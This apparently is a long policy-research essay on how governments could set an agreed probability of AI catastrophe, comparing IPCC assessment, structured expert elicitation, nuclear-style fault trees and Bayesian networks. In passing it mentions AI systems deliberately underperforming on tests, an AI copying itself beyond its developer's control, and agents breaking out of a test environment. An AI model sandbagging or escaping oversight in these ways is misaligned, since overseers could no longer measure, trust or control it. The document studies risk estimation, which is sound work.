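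The later history of climate sensitivity estimates is also mixed. In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom of its likely range to 1.5 °C, but in 2021 it judged the true value virtually certain to be higher. The 2013 report had therefore set the low end too low. But the 2021 report also lowered the top of the likely range, from 4.5 to 4 °C, which is hard to explain as a correction for having understated the risk.

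In the IPCC's guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people anchor on earlier estimates. They suggest that authors write down their own assessments before any discussion. Otherwise the published range may be too narrow at both ends. For ice sheets, climate scientists have gone further and used structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from selected experts.

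An estimate of AI catastrophe risk is about an extreme outcome. The central expectation in most surveys is that no catastrophe will happen, so a panel that concentrated on expected outcomes could describe them accurately and still leave catastrophe out. Bommasani reports a long-standing criticism that IPCC reports play down extreme possibilities because they concentrate on outcomes with numerical estimates, where agreement is easiest. Bommasani adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

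The climate studies don't give governments a reason to adjust a consensus figure for AI upwards. Those studies could measure the error because satellites kept recording the rise in sea level. Nobody can measure the error in a catastrophe estimate, and a panel could also overstate the risk if the people who agreed to serve were unusually worried about it. Ressa's account of the UN Panel suggests that its members feel more pressure to understate the risk than to overstate it, but this is only their impression of their own discussions.

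### Would the procedure suit AI?

The IPCC relies on existing research, and the physical science volume of its Sixth Assessment drew on more than 14,000 publications. AI research is also abundant, but very little of it bears on the probability of a catastrophe. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received over 25,000 submissions in 2025.

Existing AI risk modelling is mostly qualitative. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what good AI risk modelling looks like. Researchers have become better at writing scenarios, but have few methods for estimating their probabilities.

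Relaxing the rules on sources would help a little. The International AI Safety Report already accepts work without peer review if its expert writers judge it to be of high quality. Under the IPCC's rules, authors could probably use the Forecasting Research Institute's full survey results as a research institution's report, but not its summary of them on the newsletter platform Substack. Either way, the estimates would be the same ones already in circulation. A panel can sort and criticise a limited literature, but expanding it would require new research, which IPCC assessments do not commission.

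Slowness is a more obvious obstacle. The IPCC agreed the outlines of the Seventh Assessment's three main volumes in February 2025 and expects to release the concluding synthesis report by late 2029. The timetable has been contentious. The priority of an October 2025 session was to agree a workplan, and the meeting had mixed results after long, difficult talks, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2025). By contrast, AI passed one of the International AI Safety Report's forecasts for 2030 within months of the report's publication.

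The rules also make it hard to update a figure between reports. Authors may correct errors they could have avoided at the time of writing, but may not add new evidence as a correction. The IPCC can issue shorter technical papers with only four weeks for each review, but those must use material from its published reports. If astronomers had worked under these rules, their estimate of asteroid 2024 YR4's chance of hitting the Earth would have stayed at 3% until the next assessment.

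Most of the delay in IPCC reports comes from their length and the need for governments to agree, and an AI body could reduce both. A report on one probability would be far shorter than a volume on climate physics. The two existing AI bodies already publish roughly every year, but governments don't approve their reports line by line. That approval is the main reason a government would find it hard to disown an IPCC conclusion.

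A shorter report would not settle the disagreement about mechanisms. Climate scientists who argued over whether climate sensitivity was 2 °C or 4 °C agreed that carbon dioxide warms the planet, and knew which physical processes to study to narrow the gap. AI researchers disagree about whether advanced systems would pursue goals their developers did not intend, and whether people could stop them if they did. Jackson and colleagues describe the structure of catastrophe scenarios and the values of their key parameters as contested. More discussion might not bring researchers closer, since they would first have to agree on what evidence should change their minds.

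Part of the IPCC's guidance could still help. When one finding depends on another, Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend assessing the cause and the effect separately. An AI panel could give one judgement on whether AI will match the best humans by 2030, and another on what would follow if it did. Members who disagreed about the overall risk might agree on one of these judgements.

### Proposals for an AI counterpart

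Bommasani's October 2025 paper proposes in detail how to apply the IPCC's methods to AI. It separates gathering evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about it. Bommasani thinks the International AI Safety Report summarises evidence well but should not take on forming a consensus. The AI summits are too political for that task, since the American message changed from AI safety in 2023 to AI opportunity in 2025. Bommasani therefore proposes NeurIPS, citing its reputation and its more than 16,000 attendees in 2024.

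The proposal starts with cheap trials. A standing working group would meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A one-year paper track would invite surveys of scientists' views and analyses of why studies conflict. The conference would also hold debates on disputed topics and survey its community before and after the event.

Bommasani's two example subjects are which tests of AI models are reliable and what thresholds should decide which developers a rule covers. Neither requires a probability of catastrophe, though agreement on both would make that probability easier to estimate.

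Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by noting that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus through sustained effort. The climate sensitivity case only partly supports this. IPCC authors were already deliberating in 2013 but could not agree on a best estimate. They could give one in 2021 because research on clouds and past warming had explained the conflict. Bommasani also suggests that researchers agree on procedures for reducing their uncertainty. This seems more promising for AI, because people can agree on which experiment to run without agreeing on what it will show.

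NeurIPS also has a conflict of interest. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on the AI industry for funding and that people from the industry help lead it, but thinks rules like those for reviewing papers can manage the conflict. Such rules might be enough for advice on which tests are reliable, but they would be less convincing for a risk estimate that could force the conference's sponsors to stop training their models.

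The surveys come closest to producing an estimate. NeurIPS could ask thousands of researchers for the probability of a defined catastrophe, hold a debate, and ask again. The change between the two rounds would show which arguments changed people's minds. But a survey records opinions without assessing them, and technical knowledge of AI does not make someone good at forecasting rare events.

Bommasani wrote the main text before the UN Panel existed and added in a footnote that President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might jeopardize the Panel's role. The Panel has since begun publishing, but neither its mandate nor Bommasani's trials include agreeing on a probability.

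Governments could give the UN Panel the job of producing the estimate without copying the whole IPCC procedure. They could approve the definition of the event, the choice of experts and the method line by line, but only once and before anyone had produced a number. The authors could then publish the estimate and update it every few months without further approval. Governments would have less control over the result than they have over an IPCC summary, and a government that disliked the figure could say it had approved only the method.

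## Structured expert elicitation

Structured expert elicitation collects probability estimates from selected experts and combines them by a rule fixed in advance. Unlike a literature review, it can produce an estimate when nobody has published one, and its organisers can repeat it whenever the evidence changes.

*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) traces the method to a 1975 study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which found large differences between experts and so raised the question of whose judgement to trust. Analysts have since used elicitation to estimate volcanic hazards, the doses at which bioterror agents cause illness, and the condition of underground gas pipes. Three protocols are now widely used: Cooke's classical model, IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) and SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework).

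### From choosing experts to a combined figure

The organisers first choose the experts. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) recommends 10–20 people with varied backgrounds, because groups gain little accuracy beyond 6–12 members. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) recommends four to eight for SHELF, because the group has to hold a real discussion.

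The organisers then define the quantity so exactly that no two experts can read the question differently. For AI, that means specifying the event, deadline, scenario and policies before anyone gives a number. They also train the experts to express uncertainty as probabilities. O'Hagan reports that when the European Food Safety Authority first tried a remote elicitation, it emailed detailed instructions, and the answers showed that the experts had either not read or not understood them.

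Next, each expert answers alone. How the questions are asked matters a great deal. O'Hagan asked people attending his courses for the probability that more than 8 million Muslims lived in England and Wales, and for the probability that more than 2 million did. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities to both, because the larger number had become an anchor. An AI expert who has heard Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% many times is already anchored before the first question.

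Splitting a category also raises the total probability people give it. O'Hagan asked another group how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. People who saw a single category for fewer than 60 medals gave it 7.7% on average, while people who saw that range split in two gave the two parts a combined 10.4%. A questionnaire that listed misuse, loss of control and war as separate routes to an AI catastrophe could inflate the total in the same way.

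Experts using the IDEA protocol give their lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, to limit anchoring. When the question is about a quantity, such as a number of attacks, they also say how confident they are that the true value lies inside their range. The analyst then widens or narrows each range to a common confidence level, such as 80%, so that the group can compare them.

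In IDEA and SHELF, the experts then discuss their answers. Hemming and colleagues describe a panel that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. One expert's mistake raised the first-round average to 10.16, while all the others had answered 0.50 or less. The experts caught the mistake in discussion, three of them changed their answers, and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14.

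Discussion can also make groups overconfident, as the IPCC's guidance warns, and junior experts may defer to senior ones. Cooke's protocol avoids these problems by keeping the experts apart, but this prevents them from sharing evidence. The table below compares the three protocols, using the descriptions by O'Hagan, Hemming and colleagues, and Colson and Cooke.

| | Cooke's classical model | IDEA | SHELF |
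|---|---|---|---|
| Typical panel | 4–21 experts | 10–20 experts | 4–8 experts |
| Each expert's answer | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | Lowest, highest and best guess | Plausible range, median and quartiles |
| Discussion | None | After the first answers, with no need to agree | After the first answers, aiming at a shared view |
| Combined figure | Average weighted by test scores | Usually an equal-weight average of the second answers | A distribution that the group agrees on |
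| Seed questions | Essential | Optional | Not part of the method |

In the SHELF protocol, experts try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion. People who disagree about AI as sharply as the senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report may be unable to do this. O'Hagan concludes that nobody can say which protocol is the most accurate, because nobody has randomly assigned large numbers of genuine experts to different protocols and checked their answers.

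### Cooke's weights

In Cooke's model, the organisers test experts with seed questions before relying on their estimates. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, but the experts do not. In one study that Colson and Cooke describe, nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species do to the North American Great Lakes. They also answered 13 seed questions, such as the weight of fish landed in 2006, which the US government had not yet published.

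The answers yield two scores. The first is calibration, which Cooke also calls statistical accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, about one true value should fall outside its range. There is about a 7% chance that three or more will, a 1% chance that four or more will, and a 0.2% chance that five or more will. The calibration score is a probability of this kind: the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck. The analyst calculates it from the share of true values falling in each interval between the expert's percentiles. The second score, information, measures how narrow the expert's ranges are.

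An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight at all. With C for calibration, I for information and α for the cut-off:

weight = C × I if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise

The analyst scales the weights to sum to 1 and uses them to average the experts' probabilities. For example, three experts might estimate the probability of a catastrophe, with a cut-off of 0.01.

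| Expert | Calibration | Information | Weight | Share of total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 89% | 2% |
| B | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 11% | 15% |
| C | 0.001 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 40% |

The performance-weighted estimate is 0.89 × 2% + 0.11 × 15%, or about 3.4%. Giving the three experts equal weight produces 19%. Most of the gap comes from the calibration scores. Without the cut-off, C would have so little weight that the estimate would rise only to 3.7%. Colson and Cooke report that information scores usually differ by a factor of about three within a panel, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so precise answers cannot make up for poor calibration.

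Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, explains that the analyst sets the cut-off by trying different values and keeping the one that gives the combined panel its best score on the seed questions. In the Great Lakes study, this gave weight to only two of the nine specialists. Their combined calibration score was 0.93, against 0.04 for an equal-weight average of all nine. The two methods gave similar central estimates, but the equal-weight ranges were about a third wider.

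### Performance weights against equal weights

Much of the evidence for performance weights comes from Cooke and his collaborators. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) repeatedly calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions in each of 33 professional studies and tested the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

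In the 49 studies, performance-weighted forecasts scored better overall because they were narrower and therefore much more informative than equal-weight ones. The equal-weight forecasts were slightly better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Giving up some calibration for more informative forecasts makes sense for someone managing a fishery, but a government setting a limit on catastrophe risk would care more about calibration.

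*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the early comparisons scored Cooke's method with its own formula, on the same seed questions that had set the weights. Cross-validation deals with the reuse of seed questions but not with the choice of formula. On the formula, Colson and Cooke cite a study by Eggstaff and colleagues. In 74% of its 75 million test predictions, the median of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median.

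Some other researchers found no clear advantage for performance weights. Clemen's early test favoured them in 9 of 14 studies, which chance could explain, and Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one. Colson and Cooke reply that these tests removed one seed question at a time, which biases the results against performance weights. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just before the test on the same question.

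A separate test by Cooke and colleagues makes a stronger case that experts differ in skill. If differences in score were luck, shuffling the answers among a panel's members would give a similar spread of scores. The researchers shuffled each panel 1,000 times. By chance, two or three of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Although all 516 experts were established specialists, only 133 passed the usual 5% test of calibration.

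Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) added Cooke's weights to an IDEA exercise on the Great Barrier Reef in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*. They concluded that the weights can improve a forecast but do not always do so. They describe a way for governments to avoid choosing between the methods, in which everyone agrees beforehand to use whichever combination scores best on the seed questions, even if that is the simple average.

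### Ice sheets and sea level

The nearest precedent for eliciting estimates of an extreme outcome that matters to international policy is a 2019 study of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues. Existing models could not predict how fast the ice might collapse, so the team asked specialists how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100 and combined their answers using Cooke's weights. For 2 °C of warming, the median was 26 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. For 5 °C, the median was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm.

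Cooke and colleagues' cross-validation of the exercise with 20 experts and 16 seed questions shows how fragile its weights were. They calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions, 560 sets in all. Only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from none to all of it, depending on which three questions the analyst left out. Cooke and colleagues say that such tests validate the method and not any particular set of weights. That is a serious weakness for a politically contested figure, because a government that disliked the result could point out that a different choice of three seed questions might have given all the weight to another expert.

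In its Sixth Assessment, the IPCC kept the elicited results apart from its main projections. For very high emissions, it projected a likely total sea-level rise of 0.63–1.01 m by 2100, with medium confidence. It published a separate low-confidence projection that drew on the Bamber study and on a model in which Antarctic ice cliffs collapse, and it warned governments that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m.

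An AI panel could likewise publish an elicited probability of catastrophe and label it "low confidence" to avoid claiming much for it. But coastal planners could use the IPCC's main range and treat the higher figure as a warning. An AI panel would have no main range to offer, so a treaty with an acceptable-probability budget would have to rely on the low-confidence figure.

### What AI elicitations have covered

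Elicitations about AI have so far focused mainly on cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used IDEA to ask cybersecurity experts for the probability that a criminal group with access to an imaginary AI model would successfully develop and deploy malware. The experts saw the hardest task that the model could solve on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Repeating this with harder tasks produced a scale that converts test results into probabilities.

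SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has applied the approach to whole attacks, which its models break into steps. Experts estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of succeeding at each step and the damage they do. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray et al., 2025), the experts give initial estimates with written reasons, see the group's median, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. They do not have to agree.

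Structured expert elicitation takes considerable work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) describes a single model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses that has ten uncertain factors, each of which needs an estimate at five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore gives 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each, in each of at least two rounds. The process takes weeks or months. An estimate of global catastrophe risk would need several such models, including some for loss of control, where experts have no past attacks to start from.

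Some researchers therefore want to replace the experts with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) develops a way to evaluate panels of language models and mentions an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios agreed only moderately with people's. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes using such panels to assign probabilities to the claims in a developer's argument that its system is safe, such as the claim that the company will take the system offline within a day of discovering that it is no longer safe.

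That claim is about what executives will do under commercial pressure, and Colson and Cooke caution that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour. Many steps towards an AI catastrophe depend heavily on behaviour, such as whether a company ignores a warning, a rival government stops when asked, or officials act in time.

### Whether skill carries over

Near-term seed questions about AI are easy to write. Examples could include when a company will release a model, how it will score on a test, or how many security incidents a regulator will record next quarter. Colson and Cooke suggest forthcoming reports and unpublished data as sources, and AI companies have plenty of both. The organisers would have to make sure that no expert already knew the answers, which would be difficult because some of the best-informed people work for the companies that hold the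 data.

No seed question can be about a global AI catastrophe, so the organisers would have to assume that skill at the near-term questions carries over. There is some evidence against this assumption. Colson and Cooke report that performance on general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, does not predict how well experts do in their own field. Hemming and colleagues say that the best guide to an expert's performance is past performance on closely related tasks. In the Great Lakes study, the seed questions and the real ones were about the same fish in different years. A question about a benchmark score has much less in common with one about whether humanity will lose control of AI.

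The near-term questions would mostly test whether experts can judge the speed of AI progress. An expert can be right about that and wrong about whether people could control the resulting systems, yet one who foresaw rapid gains in mathematics would receive a high weight on both subjects. A fairer design would use performance weights for the probability that AI matches the best humans by 2030, and equal weights for the probability of catastrophe if it does.

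Errors on seed questions about AI would also tend to be correlated. Cooke's scoring assumes that the questions are independent, but test scores, release dates and revenue all depend on the general pace of progress. If AI advances faster than almost everyone expected, as happened with the FrontierMath forecasts, that one surprise makes the whole panel look badly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations, related questions caused the standard score to reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18–21 related questions held only as much information as 11–13 independent ones. Adding more such questions helps very little, because if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can hold more information than about 15 independent ones.

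This can change the final figure substantially. Calleo's simplest correction scores the experts as if they had answered fewer questions. Suppose the three imaginary experts answered 20 questions but were scored as if they had answered 12. Their calibration scores would rise from 0.4, 0.02 and 0.001 to about 0.62, 0.12 and 0.02. Expert C would then exceed the cut-off of 0.01, and the combined estimate would rise from 3.4% to 8.3%, even though the experts' own estimates of the risk had not changed.

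Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a good record is little evidence of skill with very small probabilities applies to seed questions too. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of many independent events and none of them happens, it takes about 300 events to reject those forecasts at the usual 5% significance level. Most of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed had ten seed questions. Asking for a quantity instead, such as the number of people AI will kill by 2030, does not help. An expert who thinks a catastrophe has a 1% chance and one who thinks it has a 0.01% chance could give identical 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, because the catastrophe lies beyond all three.

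Experts also have trouble telling high levels of confidence apart. O'Hagan asked people how long a taxi to Heathrow might take, with some giving a time they were 95% sure of not exceeding and others a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. People who don't distinguish 95% confidence from near certainty may not distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk carefully either.

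Colson and Cooke quote a rule for when elicitation is suitable. The ideal subject is something that scientists could measure in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which experts can estimate from tests on other animals. They place the behaviour of a god at the other extreme, because no field has relevant measurements of it. The cyberattack questions are close to the toxicology case, because experts have records of real attacks. Loss of control is somewhere in between, because researchers can study misbehaviour in present systems but do not know how well it predicts the behaviour of much more capable ones. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, reach a conclusion similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's and recommend that governments test their ability to respond across many scenarios.

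### Who counts as an expert

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop considered three kinds of expert: specialists in the relevant field, people with strong forecasting records, and language models acting as experts. They thought specialists gave the most valid judgements, but that very few people understand both a field such as biosecurity and the current state of AI. They were unsure whether generalist forecasters could handle the technical questions. Jackson and colleagues warn that using language models risks circularity, since the systems giving the estimate would be built like the ones under assessment. Policymakers might also refuse to accept a risk estimate from an AI, even an accurate one.

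Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are all poor guides to who will give good judgements. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of each other matched their years of experience and publication records, but not their performance. A panel of the most cited AI researchers would look authoritative, but there would be no assurance that its estimates were accurate.

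For SHELF, O'Hagan advises organisers to leave out people whose opinions are too firmly held, and to let high-ranking ones send their views in writing. Many of the best-known people in the debate over AI risk have publicly defended a position for years. Leaving them out would make discussion easier, but both sides could then say that the panel had excluded their strongest advocates.

The choice of members could decide the result. Suppose a panel averages the estimates of ten experts, each of whom puts the probability of catastrophe at either 0.1% or 20%, roughly the two ends of the published range. If all ten say 0.1%, the average is 0.1%. It rises to 2.1% if one member says 20%, to 6.1% if three do, and to 12% if six do. If a treaty capped the risk at 1%, the choice of a single member could determine whether the world was complying.

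Performance weights would not remove this power, because they can only redistribute influence among the people who agreed to take part, and whoever writes the seed questions affects who gains it. Balanced nominations would help, but governments would first have to agree on what balance means. They could give worried and unworried experts equal numbers of seats, or recruit at random from a list of researchers, and the two rules could produce very different figures.

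Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing every expert's final estimate, under a code name, alongside the combined estimate. If an AI body also published each expert's background and scores on the seed questions, any government could recalculate the combined estimate using the experts it preferred and see how much it changed.

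## Risk models built by a technical agency

A technical agency could list the ways a catastrophe might happen, estimate the probability of each step and calculate the total probability, instead of asking experts for it directly. Regulators already rely on such calculations for physical machines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites US aviation rules, which require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

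### From single steps to a total

Nuclear engineers use a diagram called a fault tree, which starts with a disaster and works backwards to its causes. For a group to cause a pandemic with AI's help, it must attempt to do so, get useful help from an AI system, and make and release the pathogen. All of these steps are necessary, so an "AND" gate joins them. The help could come from a public system whose safeguards fail or from a stolen system. Either is enough, so an "OR" gate joins those two.

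An event tree starts with a trigger and works forwards. If the trigger is an AI system copying itself to computers outside its developer's control, the first branch might be whether the developer notices, the next whether the developer can shut down the copies, and so on until the harm happens or someone prevents it.

At an AND gate the analyst multiplies the probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. At an OR gate with independent routes, the analyst calculates the chance that every route fails and subtracts it from 1. With invented figures, suppose that the safeguards have a 20% chance of failing and that thieves have a 10% chance of stealing a suitable system. The chance that the group gets help is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that a capable group tries within five years, a 20% chance that it succeeds once it has the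 help, and a 10% chance that the outbreak then kills a tenth of humanity. The probability of the whole path is:

0.10 × 0.28 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.00056, or 0.056%

The agency would repeat this for other routes to catastrophe. If it estimated a 0.3% risk from loss of control and 0.2% from a war that AI escalates, the total would be just under 0.56% over five years.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400 after its report number, was the first large-scale use of these methods. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the study. His team drew event trees from failures that could start a reactor accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and used fault trees to estimate the chance that each safety system would fail. They then estimated how much radioactive material would escape and how many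 people would die.

The team put the probability of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It estimated that with 100 reactors running, a person's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident was about 1 in 5 billion. In the team's headline comparison, this was far below the chance of dying from a lightning strike and less than a millionth of the chance of dying in a car crash.

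The meltdown figure sounds much less reassuring, because it implies a 1 in 200 chance each year that one of the 100 reactors would melt down, or about 14% over 30 years. The two results are compatible because the team expected most meltdowns to kill few people or none, but nobody could have inferred one from the other. An American Physical Society panel also objected that the team had counted only deaths in the first 24 hours, leaving out cancers that might appear years later.

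After congressional hearings in 1976, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues delivered the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* in September 1978. According to the NRC's summary, they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the team had greatly understated the error bounds. They also found that the team had ignored or evaded some sound objections and had written so unclearly that reviewers struggled to follow the reasoning. Lewis still commended the method. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the American television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, he agreed that the team's findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

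In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and accepted that the peer review had been inadequate. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes a further passage in which the commission said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. The electricity industry's research institute disagreed about the numbers, arguing in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that if the team had understated the risk, it was by a factor of less than 4, and that it had more probably overstated it.

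Two months after the withdrawal, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began with a small loss of coolant, and the operators' response made it worse. Rasmussen's team had judged small leaks more likely than large breaks and had allowed for human error. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident restored the study's credibility. It was good evidence that the team had listed the right kinds of failure, but weak evidence for the figure of 1 in 20,000, because a single meltdown is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

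The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. The NRC published a draft in 1987, substantially changed the analysis after criticism, and put a second draft through two peer reviews before releasing the final version in 1990. To handle uncertainty, it asked panels of experts for probability distributions for the most important unknowns. Analysts then recalculated the risk many times with values drawn from those distributions, which gave a range of possible risks for each plant. Rasmussen later pointed out that the two studies' estimates for a core melt were close and that their ranges overlapped. Although the central estimate had changed little, the NRC had become more open about how wrong it could be.

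An AI agency could adopt the ranges and the outside review from the start. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop on AI risk modelling said that reviewers need to be independent, so an organisation that sells services to AI developers should not later audit those developers.

### How errors grow along a chain

Lewis's complaint about error bounds matters even more for AI, because errors in the steps multiply. If a path has five steps, each with an estimated probability of 20% that could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way, the true probability of each step could be anywhere from about 7% to 60%. Multiplying the five 20% estimates gives 0.032%.

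If a risk model multiplies five estimates that are each uncertain by a factor of 3, the uncertainty of the product depends on how the errors are related. If they are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel. They combine as the square root of the sum of their squares on a logarithmic scale, which makes the product uncertain by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12. If all five errors run in the same direction, none cancel and the factor is 3^5, or 243.

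| Errors in the five steps | Uncertainty of the product | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Factor of 12 either way | 0.003% | 0.4% |
| All in the same direction | Factor of 243 either way | 0.0001% | 8% |

An agency that assumed independent errors could announce that this path was safely below a 1% cap, even though the risk could be as high as 8% if the errors were shared.

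In AI risk models, the same error is likely to affect several steps. A system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so an analyst who underestimates one ability will tend to underestimate the other. Some AI systems may also deliberately underperform on tests, or testers may fail to draw out everything a system can do, and every estimate that relies on those tests would then be too low. SaferAI warns in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the uncertainty from this possibility, if included, would outweigh every other uncertainty in its models.

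An agency could estimate how strongly the errors in different steps are correlated, but this is a lot of work. A model with five steps has 10 pairs to consider, and one with ten steps has 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume the errors are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

### SaferAI's cyber models

SaferAI has applied the approach to AI-assisted cyberattacks in six steps. Its researchers first combine types of attacker, target and method, which can produce 560 scenarios, and keep the most important. They break each scenario into factors and use incident reports and past cases to estimate the risk without AI. Next, they choose tests of AI ability and have experts link the results to each factor. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' answers and multiplies them to produce a distribution of annual losses.

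*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents nine such models. In seven, access to the best AI systems of 2025 increased expected losses, most of all for phishing by amateurs. Expected losses fell in the other two, which covered espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The paper attributes the decrease partly to its use of language models in place of experts, because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average.

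Human experts estimated AI's effects for only one of the nine risk models. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. For the other eight models, the team used an AI model playing five imaginary experts. For the scenario both assessed, the AI model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The calculation multiplies three such quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, the total would be 37 times smaller. The actual totals differed by more than a factor of ten in places, an example of how errors in the same direction compound.

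In one small, more encouraging test, the researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. Specialists can apparently spot a wrong number in a field with many past attacks. There is no such record for loss of control, and SaferAI acknowledges that there is also no baseline without AI to start from.

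The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Even accurate figures would not amount to an estimate of global catastrophe risk, because the models estimate average annual losses in dollars. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about that average, so they probably understate rare and extreme attacks. SaferAI also wanted a single total to compare with a limit, but found that credible estimates needed such detailed scenarios that it had to cover fewer of them.

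### Updating the figure with a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network adds a rule for revising the estimate. It represents each variable as a node with several possible states, and arrows show which variables influence which. When an analyst enters new evidence at one node, a program recalculates the probabilities at all the others.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend these networks for setting limits on AI risk. They criticise AI companies' current thresholds for being binary, with no probabilities attached, and for leaving words such as "meaningful" undefined. Their case study breaks AI-assisted phishing into variables that researchers could measure. They do not propose a limit.

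A network could supply an agreed size for each revision to a catastrophe estimate, which the asteroid centres had and the UN Panel on AI lacked. Suppose an agency gives a 10% chance that developers have failed to control the goals of their latest systems. It puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% if they have failed and 0.1% if they have not, so its overall estimate is 0.59%. AI agents then break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in 2026. If the agency had judged such an incident 60% likely if developers had failed and 10% likely if they had not, the chance that they have failed rises from 10% to 40%, and the overall estimate rises to 2.1%.

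If the agency had assumed a 30% chance of an incident without uncontrolled goals, instead of 10%, the estimate would have risen only to 0.99%. That is below a 1% cap, while the 10% assumption puts the estimate above it, and nobody has the data to choose between the two assumptions. Publishing the assumption before the incident would at least stop anyone from adjusting it afterwards.

Jackson and colleagues note two limits of the method in their workshop paper. The arrows in a standard network can't form a loop, so it can't directly represent two companies that each speed up in response to the other. Large networks also need an impractical number of estimates. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of their values.

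### Paths that nobody listed

Trees and networks contain only the routes that someone thought of. If the three invented routes that totalled 0.56% left out others that added as much again, the true probability would be about 1.1%, and the official figure would wrongly put the world under a 1% cap. Workshop participants concluded that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds. A lower bound still helps in deciding which weakness to fix first, but enforcing a cap requires an upper bound. The total may not even be a lower bound, because analysts may have overestimated the probabilities of the steps they listed.

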